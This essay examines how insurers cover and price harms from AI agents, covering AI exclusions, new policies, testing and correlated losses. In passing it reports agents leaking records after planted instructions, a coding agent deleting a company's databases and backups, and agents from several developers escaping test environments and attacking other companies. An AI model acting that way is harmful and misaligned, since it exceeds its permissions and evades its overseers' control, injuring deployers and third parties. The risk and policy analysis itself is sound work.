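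Part of the problem was a lack of data. American states required companies to report breaches of personal data, but most organisations did not have to report ransomware and other attacks. Early cyber policies therefore covered little except data breaches. When insurers expanded their cover, they had to predict the behaviour of criminals who kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose far more than insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

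Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but often not whether it had set it up properly. They then based most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry. Two travel companies of the same size would pay about the same, even if only one had tight permissions, so the careful company would get little reward. Insurers could have checked more thoroughly, but they worried that customers would leave for a rival with an easier form.

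Even after an attack, insurers often failed to learn which precautions would have stopped it. They supply lawyers to manage the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record what safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, and finds that efforts to keep investigations confidential may leave both the client and other companies less secure in the long run. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that an investigation should also help others avoid similar attacks. The Closed Claims Project could help others in this way because it let researchers study what had gone wrong while protecting doctors' confidentiality.

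Much of this criticism comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Schwarcz co-wrote the 2022 critique with Abraham and is an author of all three works on cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Wolff's article describes how cyber insurers operate and gives good reasons to doubt that insurance made companies safer. It does not measure the effect, because it does not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones. The effect would be hard to measure because companies that worry most about hackers may both buy more cover and protect themselves better.

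Insurers have also had one partial success, in that many cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (lead author Trout) suggests that insurers could have softened the ransomware surge by requiring it earlier. Competition for customers had made strict conditions hard to impose. If the paper is right, insurers can spread a simple precaution once its value is clear, but they may do so only after paying for a disaster.

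Trout also points out that cyber insurers have priced their policies fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums in claims. This is reassuring evidence that insurers can pay victims, but it is little evidence that they prevent losses, because an insurer can make money by charging every customer enough to cover the careless ones.

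### Which record agents resemble

Agents cause too many kinds of harm for any one of these comparisons to fit all of them.

| Harm | Closest comparison | How much an insurer is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| An agent books the wrong flight or pays the wrong person | Frequent car accidents | Little, because most deployers already want to prevent it |
| An agent driving a vehicle injures someone | Car accidents | A good deal |
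| An agent gives a doctor dangerous advice | Anaesthesia | Possibly a good deal, if hospitals and insurers share claims |
| A planted instruction makes an agent leak records | Computer security | Some, mainly through basic precautions |
| A hiring agent discriminates | Insurance against employees' lawsuits | Uncertain, because insurers may focus on avoiding lawsuits |
| An agent takes a stranger's place in a gym class | None of them | Hardly at all, because such victims rarely claim |
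| A criminal uses an agent to attack a hospital | Crime | Not at all, because the criminal won't buy cover |

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to predict crashes by self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and could become frequent enough to study. Wrong bookings by the travel company's agent are also easy to notice, and insurers could soon have plenty of data on them. But the company already has a reason to prevent these mistakes, because it loses money and clients when they happen.

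Leaks are a harder case, though not as hard as ransomware once was. American states require companies to report breaches of personal data, so insurers have some idea how often they happen, but they know much less about how often an agent is responsible. An attacker can also change a planted instruction as soon as deployers learn to block it. Tight permissions still help against any such instruction, because an agent cannot export records it cannot open. An insurer could make them a condition of cover without knowing how the next attack will work.

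Insurance may even encourage some attacks. A thief who knows that the travel company's insurer will pay a ransom for stolen records has more reason to steal them. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) explains that deductibles and required precautions are poorly suited to this problem, which arises when insurance changes the behaviour of someone other than the customer. A deductible would give the travel company a reason to be careful, but the thief would still expect the insurer to pay.

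Trout's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, calls for "engagement and intervention" rather than blind optimism. In the longer paper, Trout argues that even crude prices can reduce harm. If insurers charge more for every agent that handles passport numbers, some deployers will stop using such agents, even if careful deployers get no discount. That would reduce leaks but could also drive out deployers whose agents are safe and useful. This benefit is weaker than the one supporters of compulsory insurance usually promise.

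Trout adds that a government agency would also find AI risks hard to assess. Schwarcz and Wolff agree, but note that a government can require companies to report incidents, whereas insurers failed for more than two decades to collect such data on their own. Insurers could use required reports to set prices, and researchers could use them to check whether insured deployers had fewer leaks.

### Whether direct tests solve the problem

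*Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers a further reply, specific to businesses that build and deploy agents. Insurers can test an agent before they cover it, so they don't have to wait for years of claims or trust a questionnaire. Several of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in this being true.

An agent is easier to experiment on than a company's network, though insurers can also hire people to attack a network, as the report acknowledges. An insurer could copy the travel company's agent, give it fake customer records, and expose it to thousands of planted instructions without endangering anyone. It could then tighten the agent's permissions and repeat the test to see how much the change helped. Cyber insurers lacked this kind of evidence about which precautions work.

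Some evidence already suggests that tests can find differences between AI systems. The report describes an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied widely, although the models were of similar age and ability. The companies' safeguards seemed to explain most of the variation, which an insurer that looked only at revenue would have missed.

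A perfect test result can still leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent resists all of 1,000 planted instructions, an insurer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar ones would succeed. But if the agent encountered 200 of them in a year, the chance of a leak that year could still be as high as 45 percent. For the insurer to be equally confident that the chance was below 1 percent, the agent would have to resist about 60,000 planted instructions without a failure. Software might be able to run that many tests, but real attackers may also try something that none of them included.

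The test result also becomes outdated when the deployer changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. The insurer would then have to learn of the change and repeat at least some tests.

A test of the agent also doesn't show whether the employee who approves exports reads the requests. An insurer could check by occasionally sending false requests and counting how many the employee approves, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails, though the travel company might not welcome the intrusion.

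Competition could therefore undo much of the benefit. If one insurer demands 60,000 tests and false export requests, while another asks for a two-page form at the same price, many deployers will choose the form. A law that made insurance compulsory could prevent this by requiring every insurer to carry out a minimum test. Officials would then have to define an adequate test and update it as agents changed, which supporters of regulation by insurance had hoped to leave to the market.

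## How cover for AI agents is written and priced

Few insurers test AI agents yet, but many would probably have to pay if an agent caused harm. Most business policies don't mention AI, so an insurer that covers a travel company's professional mistakes may also be covering mistakes by the company's AI agent. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, estimates that it accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents in March.

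Silent coverage costs the travel company nothing extra, but it may not be worth much. The insurer never asked about the agent, so it gives no discount for tight permissions, and nobody knows whether a claim would succeed until someone makes one. By the end of 2026, insurers were replacing silent coverage, some by excluding AI from older policies and others by selling affirmative coverage, which specifies which AI losses the insurer will pay.

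### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it offered them three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each one removes:

| Form | Losses it removes |
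|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a company's products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition covers both a program that only drafts emails and an agent that makes payments. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" such a system, and Lyons (2026) warns in *Arising Out of AI?* of a new generation of disputes over how broadly they apply. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to draft walking directions to a hotel and sends them to a traveller, who is hurt while following them. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the employee checked the directions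 before sending them.

The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed broader wording that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could then lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. This would often hurt the claimant too, since the company might have no other way to pay. A lawyer suing the travel company would therefore have good reason to leave AI out of the complaint.

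More than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and the insurers seeking them include Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. An insurer files to get a state regulator's permission to use a form, but may never use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusions. But by September the Insurance Services Office's exclusion was already on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's services.

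CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that shows how eight types of business insurance treat 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded. That count overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. For example, privacy breaches involving AI remained insurable under separate cyber policies. The travel company could lose AI cover under its general liability policy and still have some protection against a leak.

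John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). More exclusions may follow, because Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting some specifically for AI agents.

### Two incidents that test the wording

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Salangsang (2026) points out in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that cyber policies usually assume an intruder. The agent had valid credentials with too many permissions, so there was no intruder and possibly nothing to trigger a payment.

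The travel company's leak would fall between this and an ordinary hack. The attacker who planted the instruction never logged in to the company's systems, and the agent that sent the records had permission to open them. An insurer could reasonably call the leak an attack or a mistake by the company's own software, and a court may have to decide which it was if the policy wording doesn't make that clear.

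Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, said it would still pay when an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. That would help with some leaks but might not help a company in PocketOS's position.

The second incident is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had spent nearly four days in its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. The breach affected no customer data. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and attacked other companies, with no reported damage.

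The Hugging Face case had no deployer to insure, because OpenAI was testing its own models. A law that required insurance only from businesses that build agents on a developer's model would not have applied. Hugging Face was a third party with no contract to rely on. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

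The two companies' insurers could see the same event differently. For Hugging Face it was a break-in, which cyber policies are meant to cover. OpenAI's insurer might have to decide whether an agent counts as a "user" under the policy. CSIS notes that if the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, but that is little use to a victim if the policy's wording doesn't cover the accident.

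### What affirmative policies pay for

On 10 November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, the policy's definition of an "AI Incident" includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, exposing data without authorisation or giving inaccurate output. The definition doesn't require an intruder, so it fits the PocketOS deletion much better than a traditional cyber policy does.

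The policy can pay for investigating the incident, isolating the agent and recovering money lost in transactions. It can also cover the usage charges an agent runs up if it gets stuck in a loop. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent that pays suppliers misreads approval statuses and sends duplicate payments, and a supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money.

A deployer also has to check which losses the policy covers after an incident triggers it. The third-party claims that Bacudo lists concern discrimination, copyright and trademarks, bodily injury and property damage. A leak of passport numbers would count as an AI Incident, but the travellers' fraud losses would be purely financial, so the travel company should ask whether Cowbell would cover them. Cowbell also sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, so state guarantee funds generally wouldn't pay claims if Cowbell failed.

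Other insurers' products differ in what triggers a payment and how much they will pay:

| Provider | What triggers or qualifies for payment | Published maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell, AI liability policy | An "AI Incident" | None published |
| Cowbell, Prime One | Cyber incidents, including AI-related ones | $10 million |
| Munich Re, aiSure | An AI system performs below an agreed standard | None published |
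| Armilla | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses from an agent certified under its AIUC-1 standard | $50 million |

Cowbell (2026) designed Prime One for companies with annual revenues of $250 million to $1 billion, so it is not for the travel company. Munich Re's product works more like a guarantee. If Munich Re and a deployer agreed that an agent should book the right flight 99 percent of the time and it did so only 97 percent of the time, the deployer could file a claim. This protects the deployer's investment in the agent but does little for a traveller whose passport number has leaked.

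Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a newer approach that would combine control and insurance in one firm. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and bear the remaining risk itself.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers emphasise different dangers. Munich Re's public materials focus on model performance, while Coalition's focus on deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Two policies labelled "AI insurance" may therefore cover different accidents. Some insurers also leave out most deployers. AXA XL's AI extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's service.

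Even a policy that clearly covers an agent may have a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Salangsang gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays at most $500,000 for AI claims. With this policy, the travellers could collect $1.5 million from the travel company and its insurer together after a $10 million leak, leaving them with $8.5 million in losses. Without the sublimit, they would be left with $4 million.

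### What an insurer asks and tests

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sets out how an insurer should decide whether to cover an agent and at what price. Much of this is a proposal, not current practice. Its authors have commercial interests in the subject. Four of them, including the lead author, are affiliated with AIUC, which sells insurance for agents and writes the AIUC-1 standard. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

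The insurer would first ask whether customers deal with the agent directly, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it has. It would also ask who is responsible for AI risk at the company and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. They should know, for example, the "rule of two", which allows an agent no more than two of the three sources of risk that OpenClaw combines: untrusted content, private data, and the power to communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The travel company's booking agent has all three, so an insurer might ask the company to remove one.

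Benchmark scores let an insurer compare AI models but reveal little about a particular agent. Performance evaluations measure how often that agent fails at the work it will actually do. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out how badly it can fail. Chaos testing deliberately introduces faults, for instance by giving one agent false data to see whether others pass it on.

A recognised standard can save each insurer from designing all this for itself. The report compares four:

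| Standard | Publisher | How often it changes | Can a company be certified? | Must an AI system reach set test scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Probably every five years | Yes | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Every few years | No | No |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | Yes | No |
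| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Yes |

AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against false output and requires agents to pass outside tests for it, whereas ISO 42001 does not mention the problem by name. This makes AIUC-1 more useful to an insurer but more burdensome for a small deployer. AIUC's staff have a reason to prefer their own standard. The report discloses this conflict and notes the standard's drawbacks, but the comparison does not show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

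### How an insurer could set the price

The report's pricing formula, slightly rearranged, is

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time the company uses the agent, and exposure is how often the company uses it. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design, its industry, and the risk that many customers suffer losses together.

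Suppose the travel company's agent handles 100,000 bookings a year, each booking has a one in 10 million chance of a leak, and a leak would cost the insurer $9 million. The expected payout is $90,000 a year. If the insurer takes off 10 percent for the agent's design, adds 20 percent because the agent handles passports, adds another 25 percent for shared risk and wants a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is $135,000. The formula has no separate term for inspections or claims staff, so the insurer would have to include those costs in the existing terms.

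The chance of a leak is the hardest number to estimate. An insurer would need about 30 million simulated bookings without a leak to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million. It would probably do better to estimate separately how often the agent encounters planted instructions and how often it obeys them. It must also avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If tight permissions have already lowered the leak rate measured in tests, a further discount for them would make the policy too cheap.

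#### Why past claims go out of date

Insurers usually estimate probabilities from past claims. The report argues that this will work badly for agents, because the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a company whose agent could handle a one-hour task when its policy began might have an agent that could handle an eight-hour task a year later. The company would also have found new uses for the agent, and attackers would have found new weaknesses in it.

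AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that old figures can mislead insurers. From 2023 to 2025, recorded AI incidents grew by about 100 percent a year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80 percent. In 2025, an insurer still using the 2023 rate would have expected about five times as many incidents as were recorded. But the worst incidents were becoming more expensive, so the insurer could overcharge for routine errors and still have too little money for a disaster. AIUC warns that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident.

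Figures for how much an incident costs probably stay accurate longer than figures for how often incidents happen. Replacing a passport costs the same whether an AI agent or a clerk leaked its number, so insurers can use data from ordinary breaches to estimate the cost of incidents caused by agents.

#### Pricing from records of what agents do

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing cover from traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions. The method classifies each action, such as reading a file, sending a message or deleting data. It then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

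The method combines the scores with details of the customer and the policy to estimate the insurer's expected payment:

L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

p is the chance of a claim, v measures how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, and E means the average over possible losses. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a $10 million leak, and the policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $9 million limit. If the evidence is clear and the customer keeps no other share of the loss, L is $90,000.

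If v fell to one half, L would fall to $45,000, although the travellers would suffer just as much. An insurer using the formula this way could charge less for an agent whose actions are hard to trace. Making good records a condition of cover would be safer.

In a test on 25,000 simulated tasks with four types of customer, charging every customer of the same AI product one price produced an average error of $17,700 per task. Using traces cut this to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would tend to leave, which is the adverse selection problem that insurers fear.

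Better pricing did not prevent losses by itself. In 1,000 real records of coding agents, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases fell by 72 percent only when the records were also used to decide which tasks needed a review or other safeguard before the agent went ahead. This approach required reviewing 18.8 percent of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3 percent to achieve the same protection.

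The pricing result is limited because no insurer has a large set of real claims to check it against. The researchers used their own rules to turn traces into dollar losses, and the $569 error measures how closely the prices matched those losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels, which suggests that the rules are sensible but not that the amounts are right. In a separate test on 5,000 real coding records, the score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

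Even when prices were accurate, premiums in the simulation covered claims and administrative costs only 4.5 percent of the time. Adding a large charge for rare, expensive losses raised that to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought cover. The method also needs an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, so it might suit the booking agent, but not a general assistant that can do anything its user asks.

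### Monitoring agents with developers' data

The price of a policy can be wrong within months if the deployer changes its agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends repeating tests about once a quarter and auditing all safeguards once a year. This would be expensive for small customers, so it expresses the hope that insurers will eventually get much of the information they need from developers. Cyber insurers already receive some security data from cloud providers.

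A developer could tell an insurer which model a deployer uses, how often, which tools the model tries to use, whether its content filters are on, and how many requests they block. If the travel company said its agent only changed bookings, but the developer's logs showed requests to make payments, the insurer could ask about the discrepancy before anything went wrong. The insurer could also charge by use, as some car insurers charge by the mile, so that a company with a rarely used agent would pay less.

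The developer's data would not cover downloaded models or show whether anyone properly reviews exports. Deployers may also object to sharing commercially sensitive records. Cowbell already offers connectors that let businesses using Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT see its AI risk factors, but these do not involve a developer reporting on its customers.

If developers shared usage data with insurers, they would also regain some of the influence that insurance was supposed to replace. A deployer that needed a good usage report to get affordable cover would have to pass the developer's filters as well as satisfy the insurer. Still, the developer would not have to decide how a booking agent should work, and insurers could reach different conclusions from the same data.

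### When the deployer makes a claim

After a leak, the insurer would first help the travel company stop the agent, restore a safe version and preserve its records. Cyber insurers already arrange lawyers and investigators for their customers, but few of these specialists know how to interrupt an agent mid-task. The insurer would then work out what caused the loss, whether the policy covers it and how much to pay.

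When an AI agent causes a loss, the business using it may blame the developer, while the developer may say that the business gave the agent too much access (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The cause could decide whether the insurer pays, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends excluding losses caused by failures in the developer's model. The paper also says that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell these failures from a deployer's own errors. If the developer supplies the logs, it has an interest in what they show.

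The policy must also specify what counts as one loss. Suppose it has a $100,000 deductible for each claim, and 20,000 travellers lose $500 each. If the leak is a single claim, the travel company pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the rest, up to the limit. If each traveller's loss is a separate claim, none exceeds the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Policies therefore contain clauses that group related losses together, but the usual tests of time and place work poorly for software. The report suggests that policies specify which shared causes make losses related, for instance whether similar errors from one faulty set of data are a single loss.

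### Whether insurers' refusals are useful

CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. If insurers routinely add AI exclusions when they renew policies, it expects companies to adopt AI more slowly. Small firms would be worst off, since the new specialist policies are few and mostly have low limits. CSIS contrasts this with China, where the government told insurers in March 2026 to expand cover for AI and other priority technologies. But the state controls China's largest insurers, so their willingness to cover AI is weak evidence that the risk is profitable to insure.

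The evidence that exclusions slow adoption is still weak. In one survey, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but out of worry about errors rather than a lack of insurance. AIUC estimates that insurers' failure to support AI could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over ten years. AIUC got this figure by changing one number in an approximation of an International Monetary Fund model, so it assumed that insurance affects adoption and did not measure the size of the effect.

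In May 2026, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey replied that such fears would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. Cowbell's policy is some evidence for this. CSIS answers that government help with data and standards could bring that market years sooner. CSIS also recommends licensed safety verifiers, an idea developed by Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the CSIS research.

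Refusing cover can also be useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls exclusions a "healthy market correction" because they stop insurers from covering risks they never priced, and it describes insurability as a "mark of confidence" in a technology. Refusals can slow adoption, which is sometimes the right result. A start-up whose agent earns $50,000 a year and causes $400,000 in expected harm should not be running it, and an insurer's refusal might persuade the start-up's clients or investors of that.

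But a refusal is evidence about an agent only if the insurer has examined it. An insurer that tests the booking agent and declines to cover it because it can open every customer record has shown the travel company why it was refused and what to fix. An exclusion for all generative AI applies equally to careful and careless companies. It mainly shows that the insurer can't tell them apart or doesn't think trying is worth the cost.

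As long as insurance is voluntary, a deployer that insurers turn down can still run its agent, but if insurance were compulsory, their refusal would amount to a ban. If the law required the travel company to have a $9 million policy and no insurer would sell it one, the company would have to switch off its agent, however careful it had been. That would be a more severe restriction than any its model's developer had imposed.

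## Failures that hit many deployers at once

An insurer may refuse to cover the travel company, even if the company has done nothing wrong, because many of the insurer's other customers have built agents on the same AI model. If the insurer covers 1,000 such deployers, one fault in the model could cause hundreds of them to leak records in the same week, and the insurer would have to pay all their claims.

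Insurance works best when losses are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers like the travel company, each with a $9 million policy and a 1 percent yearly chance of a leak. It expects ten leaks a year and $90 million in claims. If the leaks are independent, there will be between 3 and 20 in nearly every year, so $180 million will almost always cover the claims.

The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far one deployer's yearly claims typically stray from their average. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if two deployers' losses are unrelated and 1 if they always come together. With n deployers, the variance of the average claim (the square of its standard deviation) is

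σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The 1/n term comes from each deployer's own luck and shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. The rest comes from pairs of deployers suffering losses together, and it approaches ρ as the number of policies grows. In this example, σ is about $895,000 and the average claim is $90,000 per deployer.

| Correlation between deployers | Standard deviation of the average claim, 1,000 deployers | The same, 100,000 deployers |
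|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.01 | $94,000 | $90,000 |
| 0.1 | $284,000 | $283,000 |

If losses across 1,000 deployers have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the spread in the average loss per deployer is about ten times what it would be if losses were independent. Selling a hundred times as many policies would hardly reduce that spread.

Even a correlation of 0.1 can allow for a year of disastrous losses. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 the shared model works properly, and about seven deployers a year have leaks for separate reasons. In the other year, a fault in the model causes leaks at about 320 deployers. The average is still ten leaks a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $2.9 billion, or 32 years of expected claims. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for keeping that much money available, each deployer would have to pay roughly $140,000 on top of its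 $90,000 premium.

A fault in a model can cause losses everywhere the model runs, and insurers have no obvious scale for measuring it. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can measure the wind and sell policies in other regions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found that none of the 26 products it examined covers the combined losses from a model fault that hits many deployers. It also cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a developer's mistake.

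### How many agents depend on the same companies

Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The estimate uses 2025 figures from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures for models that businesses access through an API, so it may be a poor guide to agents that run on downloaded models. It also doesn't measure ρ, because two companies can use the same model and fail at different times if a fault matters only with certain tools or tasks. Nobody systematically tracks how many agents share a model, a cloud company or a data source, so insurers have to guess at the correlation.

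A deliberate change to a model can also cause failures at many deployers. In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many people found the model sycophantic. A similar change could make booking agents at hundreds of companies too willing to grant refunds. A model can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did when the US government ordered its suspension.

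*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the damage is limited because each developer offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and because most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it helps much less against a leak, because the passport numbers may be gone before anyone thinks of switching.

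Some causes of loss could affect many deployers at once, whichever model they used. One is a failure at a major cloud provider, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing that agents run on. Another is planted instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another, which researchers have demonstrated, though none has yet caused a major loss. A single appeal ruling could also make thousands of deployers liable for something their insurers never included in their premiums. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine were one reason the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s.

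### The faults that deployers' policies leave out

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude failures in the developer's model, namely false output, outages and defects. This is sensible for an insurer that wants to survive a bad year, but it means that a deployer's insurance may not cover the faults that only the developer can fix. If such a fault caused the travel company's leak, its $9 million policy would pay nothing and the travellers could again collect only $1 million. A law that required insurance but allowed this exclusion would not help them in that case.

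The exclusion also removes a party that might have pressed the developer to act. Take the fault that would cost $20 million to repair and would cause $50,000 of expected harm at each of 1,000 deployers. An insurer that covered half of those deployers would save $25 million if the developer repaired the fault. The insurer could pay for the repair, or refuse to cover agents built on the model until the developer made it. If the insurer's policies excluded the fault, the repair would save it nothing and it would have no reason to do either.

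If a planted instruction caused a leak, the insurer could blame the model, while the travel company could blame its own permissions in order to get paid.

Developers could promise to cover these losses, but their current promises are narrow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud offer customers some protection against claims about intellectual property and output. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* doubts that developers will accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build. It expects more deployers to reduce the risk themselves by also using a second developer's model. That makes their losses less correlated if the second model can do the work, but a small company would have to test and maintain its agent on both.

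### What nuclear power and terrorism insurance show

American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave them a scheme that now has three layers. Traditional insurers cover about the first $500 million of harm from an accident. The nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the layer above that.

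After an accident at any plant, the operators of all licensed reactors must pay into the industry's layer of coverage. They therefore don't have to buy $13 billion of insurance in advance, and each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. Trout cites a 1981 study of their premiums, which implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers had the advantage of covering stationary machines that their own engineers could inspect.

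Price-Anderson puts the burden on reactor operators, whose position is closer to a deployer's than to a model developer's. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes putting it on developers of the most advanced models. They would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, and victims could sue only them. They would also have to insure against these events.

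This would avoid arguments over whether the model or the deployer was to blame, and one company, rather than a thousand, would insure the shared fault. But deployers would have less to fear from a catastrophe. A developer solely liable for its customers' disasters would also have a strong reason to restrict what those customers built. Trout does not regard the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

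In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to the limit on liability because it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He is more favourable to the payments after an accident. In a later essay, he suggests that all frontier developers could owe a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes. That would make more money available to pay a judgment, though a careful developer might resent paying for harm caused by a reckless rival.

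Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism silently, including it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers bore $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Some construction projects stopped because their loans required terrorism insurance that no insurer would sell.

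Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government shares the cost of extreme attacks, and total payouts cannot exceed $100 billion a year. The act brought insurers back to the market, but it binds insurers and taxpayers rather than the people who cause the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it an outright subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government modest net revenue.

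Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments sometimes act as the insurer of last resort behind private insurers, for example after nuclear accidents. Tran questions whether public money should support private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than it is for vaccines or renewable energy. A government that offered a similar guarantee for AI could charge developers a premium or require them to meet security standards. Without such terms, the guarantee would reduce the cost of insuring their models without making them safer.

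### Insurance for developers

Insurers could pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds don't require anyone to be careful, and they provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. There is also no agreed event that would trigger payment for AI. For example, a bond that paid out when a developer's service went down for a day would pay nothing if the service kept running but leaked records.

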